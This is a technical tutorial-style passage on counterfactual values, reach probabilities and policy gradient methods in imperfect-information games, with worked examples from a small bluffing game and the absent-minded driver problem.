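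The first step is Bayes' rule, by which the posterior is the history's share of the total reach:

q(s,a) = Σ [η(h) / η(s)] η(ha, z) u(z)

The next step uses perfect recall, under which own reach cancels from the posterior and leaves only external reach:

q(s,a) = Σ [η_−i(h) / η_−i(s)] η(ha, z) u(z)

The denominator η_−i(s) is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum. What remains inside is the counterfactual value:

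counterfactual value = Σ η_−i(h) η(ha, z) u(z) = η_−i(s) q(s,a)

(An earlier formula in the paper has player i's own reach of z in place of η(ha, z), which does not fit this last line.)

For player 2's call, the sum is 1/4 × (−2) + 1/8 × 2 = −1/4. Dividing by the external reach of 3/8 gives −2/3, as before.

Without perfect recall, a player's own reach probability would not cancel, so *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) weights histories by their full reach probability in that case. The value of an action then depends on the player's own earlier policy as well as on everyone else's.

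Srinivasan and colleagues derived this to settle how the two values differ. Jin, Levine and Keutzer had suggested that the values are approximately equal when an information state rarely comes up twice in one game. Under perfect recall, no information state comes up twice, but the values still differ by the factor η_−i(s). They are equal in a deterministic single-player problem, where external reach is 1. In Texas hold'em, chance deals a player any particular pair of cards with probability 1/1,326, so after the deal a counterfactual value is at most 1/1,326 the size of the corresponding q.

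### Three values for the same action

Multiplying q by the full reach of s instead of the external reach gives a third quantity, the reach-weighted value:

reach-weighted value = η(s) q(s,a) = η_i(s) × counterfactual value

Liu and colleagues define all three side by side, under the names Q-value, counterfactual value and trajectory Q-value. At the reference point they are:

| Information state | Action | q | Counterfactual value | Reach-weighted value |
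|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, entry decision | Enter | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1, holding High | Bet | 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| | Check | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Player 1, holding Low | Bet | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| | Check | −1 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Player 2, facing a bet | Call | −2/3 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| | Fold | −1 | −3/8 | −3/8 |

Once player 1 holds Low, betting as a bluff loses 1/2 on average. If player 1 always entered, they would hold Low in half of all games, so bluffing every time would contribute −1/4 per game. At the reference point, player 1 enters only half the time, so the contribution is −1/8.

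If the reach is positive, all three values rank the actions at each information state in the same order, because each action's q is multiplied by the same number. The scales differ between information states. Measured by q, betting instead of checking with Low gains 1/2, more than the 3/8 that player 1 gains by entering instead of leaving. Measured by counterfactual value, the bet gains only 1/4, and by reach-weighted value only 1/8, while the gain from entering is still 3/8. A learning method that changes the policy at each information state in proportion to these gains will therefore make its largest changes at different information states depending on which value it uses.

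The weighted values can be added directly across information states. With High, player 1 always bets, for a reach-weighted value of 3/8. With Low, player 1 bets half the time, for an average of −3/16. Leaving contributes 0, so the total is 3/16, which is J1. The counterfactual values of the same two decisions are 3/4 and −3/8, which add up to 3/8, the value of entering. To add values of q, the program would first have to weight each card by its probability.

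Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, a program needs only the policy of the player whose values it is computing to pass counterfactual values back up the tree. The harder step is multiplying the payoff at each terminal history by the probabilities of the opponents' and chance's moves, which the program must do first.

The names vary across papers. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* divides counterfactual value by the probability of reaching the information state, which makes the result comparable to q. In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013), the "expected utility" of an action includes the probability of taking the action, so it would be −1/16 for the bluff with Low. Liu and colleagues divide that probability out.

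### How earlier play changes the value

*Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020) points out that the value of an information state depends on the other players' earlier policies as well as on how play continues, because those earlier policies determine how likely each history in the information state is. The value of a single history, like that of a chess position, depends only on how the players continue from there.

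With h = 1, a bet comes from High with probability 1/(1 + b) and from Low with probability b/(1 + b). Calling instead of folding costs player 2 an extra 1 against High and gains 3 against Low, so the gain from calling is

(3b − 1) / (1 + b)

The gain from calling is +1/3 at b = 1/2, so player 2 should call, but it falls to −1/3 at b = 1/5, where player 2 should fold. The information state, its two histories and the payoffs after each are the same in both cases. Only player 1's bluffing probability differs, and player 1 has already bet by the time player 2 acts.

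The value of a call also depends on player 1's policy for cards that player 1 does not hold. For general h, the gain from calling is (3b − h)/(h + b). Even if player 1 holds Low, the value of a call, averaged over what player 2 cannot see, depends on how often player 1 would have bet with High. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, make the same point about decisions that players "counterfactually would have used", and draw a graph of how the frequency of one decision affects the value of another.

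The bluffing game has a simple chain of this kind. If player 1 bets more often with High, calling becomes less attractive. If player 2 responds by calling less, bluffing with Low becomes more attractive, since its advantage over checking is 2 − 3c. Betting more with High therefore makes betting with Low more profitable, although player 1 never holds both cards.

Kovařík and colleagues show that, under perfect recall, the value of an information state depends on the opponents' policies both before and after it, but on the player's own policy only from that point on. For example, player 1's probability of entering, e, does not affect the value of player 1's bluff. It does not affect the value of player 2's call either, but only because e cancels from player 2's posterior.

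### Why the game cannot be solved from the leaves up

When players can see everything, a program can solve a game by backward induction. It finds the best action at each of the last decisions, replaces each decision with the value of that action, and repeats this up the tree to the root.

In the bluffing game, player 2 decides last. To choose between calling and folding, player 2 needs to know b, but player 1's best choice of b depends on c. Guessing b does not help. At b = 1/2, for example, player 2's best response is to call every time, but player 1 should then stop bluffing, and the best responses cycle without reaching the equilibrium.

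Even at the equilibrium value b = 1/3, player 2's action values do not determine c, because calling and folding are both worth −1. Instead, c must be 2/3 to make player 1 indifferent about bluffing at a decision higher up the tree.

Solving the part of the tree after each card separately gives the wrong value for entering. A player 2 who knew the card would fold to a bet when player 1 held High and call when player 1 held Low. Player 1 would then get 1 with High and, by checking, −1 with Low, so entering would be worth 0. The true value is 1/3, and the difference comes entirely from player 2's uncertainty, which the separate solutions remove. Kalogiannis and Farina, in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, describe the problem as a trade-off between using private information and keeping it secret, and attribute bluffing to this trade-off.

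Small errors in beliefs can also greatly change the value of an action. If b is slightly above 1/3, player 2's best response is to call every time, and a bluff is worth −2 to player 1. If b is slightly below 1/3, player 2 should always fold, and a bluff is worth +1. Player 2's own expected payoff hardly changes between the two cases. Schmid finds the same pattern in rock-paper-scissors, where a small change in the second player's beliefs about the first player's move can change the value of each move to the first player by 1 or 2 points, while the value of the game barely changes.

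Backward induction still works for one player if everyone else's policy is fixed. As Schmid explains, a program that computes a best response first passes the opponents' reach probabilities down the tree, then works back up and picks the best action at each information state. With player 1 at the reference point, the reach probabilities are 1/4 and 1/8. Calling then has a counterfactual value of −1/4 and folding has −3/8, so player 2 calls. In a game with perfect information, the program could skip the pass down the tree.

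The same distinction applies to a claim by Srinivasan and colleagues that a program cannot compute the value of one information state recursively from the values of later ones, because the best policy at one information state depends on the policies at others. This dependence is an obstacle to finding the best policies, but not to evaluating fixed ones. For fixed policies, Kovařík and colleagues prove that the value of an information state is the average of the values of the player's next information states, weighted by the probability of reaching each.

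Search programs for poker get around the failure of backward induction by including beliefs in the description of a position. In Schmid's version, a value function takes the public information and a probability for each private hand of each player, and returns one value per hand. In Texas hold'em, the input includes 1,326 probabilities for each player. Sokota and colleagues note that such methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, and that Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

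Policy gradient methods avoid the problem in another way. They evaluate every action against the current policies, change all the policies a little, and evaluate again, without solving any part of the tree before the rest. Kalogiannis and Farina give this as their reason for relying only on gradient updates. However, any action value can go out of date as soon as an opponent's policy changes.

### Information states that play never reaches

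The formula for q divides by external reach, so it fails at any information state that the opponents or chance never bring about. Liu and colleagues assume that every chance move has positive probability, since a branch that chance never takes can be deleted from the tree. But a branch that an opponent never takes has to stay, because the opponent may start taking it.

Suppose player 1 never bets with either card, so h = b = 0. Player 2's information state then has external reach 0, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for the probability of each card. If player 2 faced a bet anyway and believed that it came from High with probability p, a call would be worth 2 − 4p. This value ranges from −2 to +2 depending on p, and the policies do not constrain p.

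One solution is to add a little random play to every policy, compute the posterior, and let the amount of randomness shrink to zero. Kovařík and colleagues do this with uniform noise, an idea they take from game theory's "trembling hand", in which players occasionally make mistakes. Under uniform noise, player 1 bets by mistake equally often with each card, so p = 1/2. A call is then worth 0, and player 2 should call. If player 1 made this mistake four times as often with High, p would be 4/5, a call would be worth −6/5, and player 2 should fold. The answer therefore depends on the type of noise, and Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is ad hoc.

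Counterfactual values are always defined, because they do not involve division by external reach. However, at an information state that the opponents' play never leads to, they are 0 for every action and give the player no guidance. For example, when h = b = 0, calling and folding both have counterfactual value 0, so player 2 has no reason to change c, even though c determines how much player 1 would gain by starting to bet.

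An own reach of 0 is less serious. If player 1 never enters, the decision with Low still has an external reach of 1/2, so q remains −1/2 for a bet and −1 for a check, and the counterfactual values remain −1/4 and −1/2. These values describe what would happen if player 1 entered. Only the reach-weighted values become 0, so a method that uses them cannot improve the decision with Low until player 1 starts to enter.

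This difference also affects what counts as a best response. An ordinary best response can choose any action at information states that the player's own earlier choices rule out, because actions there never affect the payoff. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* defines a stricter version, the counterfactual best response, which picks actions with the highest counterfactual value at every information state. A player who follows it has a sensible plan even for positions that the player currently avoids.

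Learning methods often prevent zero reach by forcing players to explore. In Kalogiannis and Farina's scheme, each player has a probability γ of picking one of their own information states at random before the game. A player who picks one takes the actions that lead towards it, then returns to their usual policy. A player with n information states therefore has an own reach of at least γ/n at each of them.

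In the bluffing game, this forces player 1 to enter sometimes but not to bet, because player 1 has no decisions after a bet. Player 2's information state could therefore still have external reach 0. Kalogiannis and Farina also require every action to have at least a small probability ε. Player 1 must then sometimes bet with each card, so player 2 always has a well-defined posterior. Player 1 must also sometimes check with High, which rules out the exact equilibrium policy h = 1.

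## The policy gradient on a game tree

The policy gradient is the list of derivatives of a player's expected payoff with respect to the probability of each action at each of the player's information states. Each derivative is the action's reach-weighted value, which is the reach probability of the information state times the action's value there.

### Derivation

Player i's expected payoff is a sum over terminal histories:

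J_i = Σ η(z) u_i(z)

Pick one information state s of player i and one action a available there. Suppose that π(a | s) changes while every other probability stays the same. (This breaks the rule that the probabilities at s add up to 1, a problem dealt with below.)

Most terminal histories do not pass through action a at s. Their reach probabilities do not contain π(a | s), so they contribute nothing to the derivative. Every other terminal history passes through some history h in s and then through the edge for a, so its reach probability splits into three factors:

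η(z) = η(h) × π(a | s) × η(ha, z)

Under perfect recall, no path visits s twice, so π(a | s) occurs exactly once in this product. The derivative of η(z) is therefore the product of the other two factors, and

∂J_i/∂π(a | s) = Σ η(h) η(ha, z) u_i(z)

where the sum runs over every h in s and every terminal history z that can follow ha. For a single h, the terms η(ha, z) u_i(z) add up to q(h,a). The sum of η(h) q(h,a) over the histories in s is η(s) q(s,a), because q(s,a) is the average of q(h,a) with weights η(h)/η(s). This gives the central result:

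∂J_i/∂π(a | s) = η(s) q(s,a) = η_i(s) × counterfactual value

Srinivasan and colleagues prove it this way. Kalogiannis and Farina get the same formula by differentiating the logarithm of each path's probability, which turns the product of edge weights into a sum.

Only two of the seven terminal histories include the bet with Low. One ends in a fold, with probability eb(1 − c)/2 and payoff +1, and the other ends in a call, with probability ebc/2 and payoff −2. Differentiating their contribution to the expected payoff with respect to b gives e(1 − c)/2 − ec, which is 1/8 − 1/4 = −1/8 at the reference point. The formula gives the same result by multiplying the reach, 1/4, by the value of the bet, −1/2.

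Without perfect recall, the factor can occur more than once. In the "absentminded driver" problem, a driver comes to two exits in turn and cannot remember whether the current one is the first or the second. Suppose the payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for missing both. If x is the probability of driving on, the expected payoff is 4x(1 − x) + x². The path that misses both exits contains x twice, so its derivative has two terms, one for each visit. The gradient still exists, but a strategy where it is zero may not be the best one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the gradient's zeros correspond to an equilibrium in which the player cannot expect to gain by changing the action on the current visit alone.

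### Why only differences between actions matter

At player 1's decision with Low, the derivatives are −1/8 for betting and −1/4 for checking. Both are negative because Low is a losing card, so extra probability on either action would give more weight to a loss. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so player 1 can only move probability from one action to the other. Moving δ from checking to betting changes J1 by −δ/8 + δ/4 = δ/8.

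In general, a permitted change adds δ(a) to the probability of each action, and these amounts sum to zero. To first order, the payoff changes by

η(s) Σ δ(a) q(s,a)

Subtracting the same number k from every action value changes this sum by −k Σ δ(a), which is zero. Such a number is called a baseline. The usual choice is the policy's average value at the information state,

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) q(s,a)

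and q(s,a) − v(s) is then the advantage of the action. With Low at the reference point, v(s) is −3/4, so betting has an advantage of 1/4 and checking has −1/4.

A program that stores the probabilities directly can take a step along the raw derivatives and then project the result to the nearest valid policy. With α = 1, the pair (1/2, 1/2) for betting and checking becomes (3/8, 1/4). Adding 3/16 to each number restores the sum to 1 and gives (9/16, 7/16). If the program first subtracts the baseline, the derivatives are 1/16 and −1/16, and the step gives (9/16, 7/16) without any correction. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that projection always removes a constant shift, so subtracting the baseline changes the result only if the program skips the projection.

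This step raises b by 1/16. Treating b as the only parameter, and setting the other probability to 1 − b, would raise it by 1/8. The two steps have the same direction, so changing the step size makes up for the factor of two.

### The softmax form

With a softmax, changing one logit changes the probability of every action at the information state. The derivative of the probability of action a′ with respect to the logit of action a is

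∂π(a′ | s)/∂θ(s,a) = π(a′ | s) [1(a′ = a) − π(a | s)]

where 1(a′ = a) is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the derivative of J_i is the sum over a′ of η(s) q(s,a′) times this expression. The part with 1(a′ = a) leaves π(a | s) q(s,a), and the rest adds up to −π(a | s) v(s), so

∂J_i/∂θ(s,a) = η(s) π(a | s) [q(s,a) − v(s)]

The derivative is reach times action probability times advantage. The advantage appears even though nobody subtracted a baseline, because the softmax already keeps the probabilities valid. For the bluff, the formula gives 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/32. (In their main text, Kalogiannis and Farina define the advantage with the opposite sign. The appendix that derives this formula uses the sign given here.)

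For unlikely actions, the softmax slows learning by more than the rate p(1 − p) alone, because the factor π(a | s) acts twice. It shrinks the step in the logit, and a given step in the logit then has less effect on the probability. Suppose there are two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the first is worth Δ more. A small step raises one logit by αη(s)p(1 − p)Δ and lowers the other by the same amount, so p changes by about

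2αη(s) p²(1 − p)² Δ

At p = 1/2, the factor 2p²(1 − p)² is 1/8. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.0002, so the policy moves about 640 times more slowly for the same difference in value. Srinivasan and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for any number of actions in games with a single decision.

### One network for many information states

When a neural network with weights w produces the whole policy, each weight affects the probabilities at many information states. The chain rule adds up the effects:

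∇J_i = Σ η(s) Σ q(s,a) ∇π(a | s)

The outer sum runs over player i's information states and the inner sum over the actions at each. All gradients are with respect to w. The reach probabilities and action values also depend on w, but a program should treat them as constants here. For example, a weight that changes the probability of entering also changes the reach of both card decisions. The term for the entry decision already counts the resulting effect on the payoff, so differentiating the reach as well would count it twice.

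A network with a single weight shows how sharing can move a decision in the wrong direction. Suppose player 1 bets with probability x whatever the card, so that h = b = x. The derivative with respect to x is then the sum of the slopes in h and b. At the reference point this is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and player 1 gains from increasing either probability. Now suppose player 2 calls with probability 4/5. The slope in h rises to 1/5, but the slope in b falls to −1/10 because bluffs now lose money. Their sum is still positive (1/10), so the gradient raises x and player 1 bluffs more often. This is the correct gradient for a player restricted to one betting probability, but a table with separate entries would have raised h and lowered b.

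### Each player follows their own payoff

Each player differentiates their own expected payoff with respect to their own probabilities, holding everyone else's fixed. Player 1 uses the slopes of J1 in e, h and b, and player 2 uses the slope of J2 = −J1 in c. If one network plays both sides, the program still has to pair each information state with the payoff of the player who acts there. Differentiating J1 + J2 through the whole network would give zero for every weight, because the sum is zero whatever the players do.

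These slopes describe what happens if the others stay put. A step with α = 0.1 along the slopes from the reference point takes player 1 to e = 0.5375 and b = 0.5125 and leaves h at 1. If c stays at 1/2, J1 rises from 0.1875 to about 0.2032. If player 2 takes the same kind of step at the same time, c becomes 0.5125 and J1 rises only to about 0.2014.

The players' slopes are not the gradient of any single function. If they were, the effect of c on the slope in b would equal the effect of b on the slope in c. In the bluffing game, the first effect is −3e/2 and the second is +3e/2. Therefore, when both players learn, the usual argument that small uphill steps must eventually reach a peak does not apply.

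### The exact algorithm

For a game small enough to visit in full, a program can compute every derivative exactly in two passes over the tree:

1. Forward pass. Compute η(h) for every history by multiplying edge weights down from the root.
2. Backward pass. Compute q(h,a) for every history and action by averaging back from the terminal payoffs. At every history h where player i acts, add η(h) q(h,a) to a running total G(s,a), using player i's payoff.
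3. Local updates. When both passes are complete, G(s,a) is the derivative of J_i with respect to π(a | s). For a softmax policy, raise each logit θ(s,a) by α π(a | s) [G(s,a) − Σ π(a′ | s) G(s,a′)].

At player 2's information state, for example, the totals at the reference point are −1/4 for calling and −3/8 for folding.

The program never divides by a reach probability, so it avoids 0/0 at information states that play never reaches. It must finish both passes before changing any policy, because otherwise some values would come from the old policies and some from the new ones.

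The running time is proportional to the number of edges. The procedure is an instance of backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a neural network. If a program computes J by working back from the terminal payoffs, the derivative of J with respect to a history's value is that history's reach probability. Automatic differentiation software will therefore produce the same numbers.

In step 3, the calculation at each information state uses only that state's totals. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to perfect recall and a separate table entry for each action, which split a gradient step into an independent problem at each information state. These problems are independent only within a single step, because the next step requires new reach probabilities and values.

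These derivatives can also be used without taking a gradient step. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared update rules on 61 decision problems in which the player forgets information. One family of rules, regret matching, gives each action a probability in proportion to its accumulated positive regret. These rules consistently did better than projected gradient descent at finding points with no uphill direction, often by orders of magnitude. The test covered only single decision-makers with imperfect recall, so it does not settle which rule is better for players with perfect recall who learn against each other.

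### A numerical check

The algorithm gives these slopes at the reference point. Each is the slope of the acting player's own payoff, and the last column gives the slope with respect to the logit of the first action listed.

| Decision | Derivatives for the two actions | Slope in the probability | Slope in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: enter or leave | 3/8 and 0 | 3/8 for e | 3/32 |
| Player 1 with High: bet or check | 3/8 and 1/4 | 1/8 for h | 0 |
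| Player 1 with Low: bet or check | −1/8 and −1/4 | 1/8 for b | 1/32 |
| Player 2: call or fold | −1/4 and −3/8 | 1/8 for c | 1/32 |

The slope in each probability is the difference between the two derivatives, since raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount. The logit slope for betting with High is 0 because h is already 1.

Finite differences provide an independent test by changing one parameter slightly in each direction and dividing the change in payoff by the change in the parameter. Player 2's expected payoff is −0.18625 when c is 0.51 and −0.18875 when c is 0.49. The difference of 0.0025 divided by 0.02 is 0.125, which matches the 1/8 in the table. The match is exact because J is linear in any single probability.

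With logits, the payoff is curved, so the estimated slope only approximately matches the exact one. Raising the logit for the bluff from 0 to 0.1 gives b = 0.52498, and lowering it to −0.1 gives b = 0.47502. The estimated slope is 0.03122, and the exact slope is 1/32 = 0.03125. The gap shrinks as the change in the logit gets smaller. A mistake such as using an opponent's payoff or leaving out a reach factor would usually cause a much larger gap, so this comparison is a useful test of a new implementation.

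### What own reach does to the gradient

The gradient includes the player's own reach as a factor, so learning slows at decisions that the player's own earlier choices make rare. Suppose player 1 enters with probability 0.01 instead of 1/2 and everything else stays at the reference point. The slopes in h and b both fall by a factor of 50, from 1/8 to 1/400. The counterfactual values do not change, so betting is still better than checking by 1/4 with either card.

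The small slopes correctly measure the effect on expected payoff. If player 1 enters once in a hundred games, raising b by 0.1 adds only 0.00025 to the average payoff. The slow learning is also temporary here, because the slope in e is still 3/8, so player 1 soon enters more often and the slopes at the card decisions recover. The slope in c also falls by a factor of 50, but the cause is player 2's external reach, which player 2 cannot change.

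Srinivasan and colleagues describe ordinary policy gradient steps as small and careful for this reason, and also analyse a stronger update. It differentiates the value v(s) at each information state separately, rather than the value of the whole game. The derivative for an action is then q(s,a), with no reach factor. With Low, betting is 1/2 better than checking on this measure, whether player 1 enters half the time or once in a hundred games. However, the combined step no longer follows the gradient of the player's expected payoff in the game.

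A program could also remove the slowdown by dividing out own reach. In an exact calculation, this is harmless as long as own reach is positive. But when a program estimates the values from sampled games, dividing by a very small own reach magnifies the sampling error, as Liu and colleagues point out.

### The zero-reach trap

Own reach causes a more serious problem when a player avoids part of the game because it has a bad plan for that part. Suppose player 1 never enters (e = 0), but if it did enter, it would check with High (h = 0) and bet with Low (b = 1). Player 2 always calls (c = 1).

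Player 1's payoff is 0. The slope in e is

(1/2)[hc + b(2 − 3c)] = −1/2

so entering more often would lose money, and e cannot go below 0. The slopes in h and b are both 0, because player 1 never gets a card. Every permitted step is therefore either harmful or without effect, and gradient ascent stops. Yet player 1 could earn 1/2 by entering, betting with High and checking with Low.

Player 1 must change all three decisions to gain anything. Entering with the old plan loses 1/2. Entering after correcting the plan for only one card earns 0, and so does correcting both plans without entering. Player 2's slope is also zero because player 2 never faces a bet. Neither player's policy changes, although the policies are far from an equilibrium.

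This point is worse than the flat spot at e = 0, b = 0 against a player 2 who always folds, because that flat spot lets go of a player who starts slightly away from it. The trap pulls nearby policies in. If player 2 keeps calling and player 1 takes very small steps along the slopes, e changes at the rate −(b − h)/2 and the gap b − h changes at the rate −e. It follows that

e² − (b − h)²/2

stays constant until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. From e = 0.1, h = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the probability of entering falls to 0 while h has risen only to about 0.106 and b has fallen only to about 0.894. Player 1 then stays there. With the same h and b, player 1 needs to start with e above about 0.57 to correct the plan before giving up on entering.

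A softmax policy never reaches e = 0, but the slopes at the card decisions shrink with e. A program that stops when the gradient is small could stop near the trap. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that this can happen in single-player problems even when the gradients are exact. The gradient may be small because the policy is nearly optimal, or because it rarely visits the states where it could do better. The second case is common when success takes a long series of correct choices. A player who has to make 20 such choices, and gets each one right with probability 1/2, reaches the end about once in a million attempts.

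If own reach is positive at every information state, a policy with no uphill direction is a best response to the opponents' current policies. The proof starts at the player's last decision on each path. If own reach is positive there and no permitted change helps, the policy already uses only the best actions, except where external reach is zero and the choice has no effect on the payoff. The same argument then applies to the decision before, whose action values now assume the best later play, and so on back to the first decision. In the trap, the argument fails at its first step, because the slopes at the card decisions can be zero even when the choices there are bad.

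Exploration fixes this by keeping a player's own reach above zero. If a rule forces player 1 to enter at least 5% of the time, then starting from the trap, the slope in h becomes 0.025 and the slope in b becomes −0.025. With α = 1, h and b meet at 1/2 after 20 steps, after which entering becomes profitable and e starts to rise. Until then, player 1 loses by exploring, at first an average of 0.025 per game.

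Kalogiannis and Farina show that when forced exploration keeps every own reach above a minimum, a player's distance from a best response is at most a constant times the largest gain predicted from the gradient. The constant grows as the minimum shrinks, so with less exploration a small gradient is weaker evidence of good play.

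## The general policy gradient theorem and what the tree simplifies

The gradient formula for a game tree is a special case of the policy gradient theorem, which applies to any environment with states, actions and rewards. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved the theorem in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999). Several of its terms simplify in a tree with perfect recall. If players can forget, the theorem still holds, but some of these simplifications fail.

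### The general theorem

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single learner. At each step the environment is in some state and the learner picks an action. The probabilities of the next reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property.

For a task that starts in a fixed state and always ends, the theorem is

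∇J = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) q(s,a)

where the outer sum runs over states, the inner sum runs over actions, and d(s) is the expected number of visits to s in one run of the task.

A task that never ends may visit a state infinitely often. One remedy is to discount rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. The weight becomes d(s) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), summed over all time steps. With γ = 0.99, a state that came up at every step would have weight 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Another remedy is to maximise the average reward per step, in which case d(s) is the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time spent in s. Sutton and colleagues prove the same formula for all these cases.

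They also credit Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan with a very similar result from 1995 for learners that see only part of the state and store their policy in a table, so a version for hidden information came before the general theorem.

### Why the change in visits does not appear

A new policy changes how often each state comes up, yet the formula has no derivative of d(s). To see why, start from the value of a state, v(s) = Σ π(a | s) q(s,a), and apply the product rule:

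∇v(s) = Σ [∇π(a | s) q(s,a) + π(a | s) ∇q(s,a)]

An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The parameters affect neither the reward nor the transition probabilities P(s′ | s,a), so

∇q(s,a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) ∇v(s′)

The gradient at s is therefore a local term, Σ ∇π(a | s) q(s,a), plus γ times the average gradient at the next state. That gradient splits the same way, and so on. After k steps, the local term at a state has weight γᵏ times the probability of being there. Adding these weights over all k gives d(s). Poupart (2026) writes out the first few rounds of this expansion in *Lecture 18*.

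In the bluffing game at the reference point, suppose player 1 changes b. The local term at the entry decision is zero because b does not affect the probability of entering. The derivative comes from further down the tree, where player 1 has Low and betting is worth 1/2 more than checking. Player 1 enters with probability 1/2 and then gets Low with probability 1/2, so the derivative is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, the slope found earlier.

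If player 1 changes e instead, the value of entering already covers the extra visits to the card decisions.

### From visits to reach probabilities

Each part of the theorem has a counterpart in the tree:

| General theorem | Game tree, for one player |
|---|---|
| State | Information state |
| Transition probabilities | Moves by chance and the opponents |
| Rewards at any step | One payoff at the end |
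| Expected visits, d(s) | Reach probability, η(s) |
| Discount, γ | 1 |

Under perfect recall, an information state comes up at most once per game, so its expected number of visits is the probability of a visit. Every game also ends, so the tree needs neither a discount nor a stationary distribution. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the discount out of their theory for this reason, although their experiments use γ = 0.99. Discounting changes the objective slightly, because a loss counts for less the later it comes.

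Some versions of the theorem, including Poupart's, replace d(s) with weights that add up to 1, and so state a proportionality instead of an equality. In a game, each player has a different constant of proportionality, which is the expected number of decisions that player makes. At the reference point it is 3/2 for player 1 and 3/8 for player 2. If a program ignored these constants, player 1's slopes would shrink to two thirds of their true size, while player 2's would grow from 1/8 to 1/3. Each player would still move in the right direction, but player 2's learning speed relative to player 1's would be four times what it should be.

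### Two limiting cases

In a one-shot game, each player acts once, without seeing the others' choices. Every information state has reach 1, so the action value, counterfactual value and reach-weighted value are all the same. The derivative for an action is its expected payoff against the opponents' current policies. In Matching Pennies, for example, player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If player 2 shows heads with probability y, heads is worth 2y − 1 to player 1 and tails is worth 1 − 2y.

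In a game with perfect information, each information state contains one history. The derivative is then η(h) q(h,a), with no average over hidden possibilities. Suppose player 2 in the bluffing game could see the card and choose a separate calling probability for each:

| Card | Reach of the bet | Call minus fold | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1/4 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Low | 1/8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Player 2 would call less against High and more against Low. In the actual game, Player 2 must use the same calling probability against both cards, and the slope for that probability is the sum of the slopes for the two cards, −1/4 + 3/8 = 1/8.

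### Why information states need not be Markov

The same addition derives the tree formula from the general theorem. Treat each history as a state. A history contains every action so far, so it has the Markov property automatically. The player must use the same probabilities at every history in an information state, so the terms for those histories share the factor ∇π(a | s) and can be grouped:

∇J = Σ Σ ∇π(a | s) [Σ η(h) q(h,a)]

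The outer sums run over information states and actions, and the bracketed sum runs over the histories in s. Under perfect recall, this bracketed sum equals η(s) q(s,a).

This argument does not require the information states to be Markov. It even applies to a player who ignores part of what they have seen, such as a player 1 who bets without looking at the card. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that the theorem still holds with hidden information and multiple players, provided the program does not use bootstrapping. Bootstrapping means training one value estimate on another estimate from later in the game, instead of on the final payoff.

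A fixed opponent is part of the environment. For player 1, an opponent who calls half the time is equivalent to a coin toss after each bet. For player 2, the environment produces a bet in 3/8 of games, and a call then wins 2 with probability 1/3 and loses 2 otherwise. Those probabilities depend on e, h and b, so player 2's environment changes whenever player 1 updates.

The theorem gives the correct gradient for whichever environment a player currently faces. Sutton and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient method with shrinking step sizes drives the gradient to zero. That proof assumes a fixed environment, so it applies to one player learning against opponents whose policies do not change.

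### The absent-minded driver

Perfect recall is what turns the expected number of visits into a probability. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, discuss the driver from the previous section, who cannot tell two exits apart and gets 0 for leaving at the first, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for passing both. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

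J = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

J is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver who always leaves gets 0 and one who always continues gets 1, so no lottery between these two plans can give an expected value above 1. Randomising separately at each exit does better, even though there is no opponent to outguess. Kuhn's theorem, which states that lotteries and conditional policies are equivalent, does not apply because the driver forgets.

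The slope of J is 4 − 6p. To recover it from the tree, add the contributions of both visits:

| Visit | Reach | Value of continuing | Value of leaving | Reach × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 1 | 4 − 3p | 0 | 4 − 3p |
| Second exit | p | 1 | 4 | −3p |

A program that counted only the first visit would get the slope 4 − 3p. This is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the program would learn to continue every time and earn 1 instead of 4/3.

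The total weight of the information state is the expected number of visits, 1 + p. At p = 2/3 this is 5/3, so it cannot be a probability. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* distinguishes this visit frequency from the reach probability, which counts only first arrivals and is 1 here. The two can differ only if a path can pass through the same information state twice. They are equal for a player who only forgets whether they turned left or right, because that player visits each information state at most once.

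Own reach also differs between the two histories: it is 1 at the first exit and p at the second. It no longer cancels from the posterior, so the driver's belief about which exit this is depends on the driver's own policy. With beliefs in proportion to visits, the first exit has probability 1/(1 + p). The two actions are then worth

- (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) for continuing
- 4p/(1 + p) for leaving

Multiplying the difference by the weight 1 + p gives 4 − 6p again. At p = 2/3, both actions are worth 8/5.

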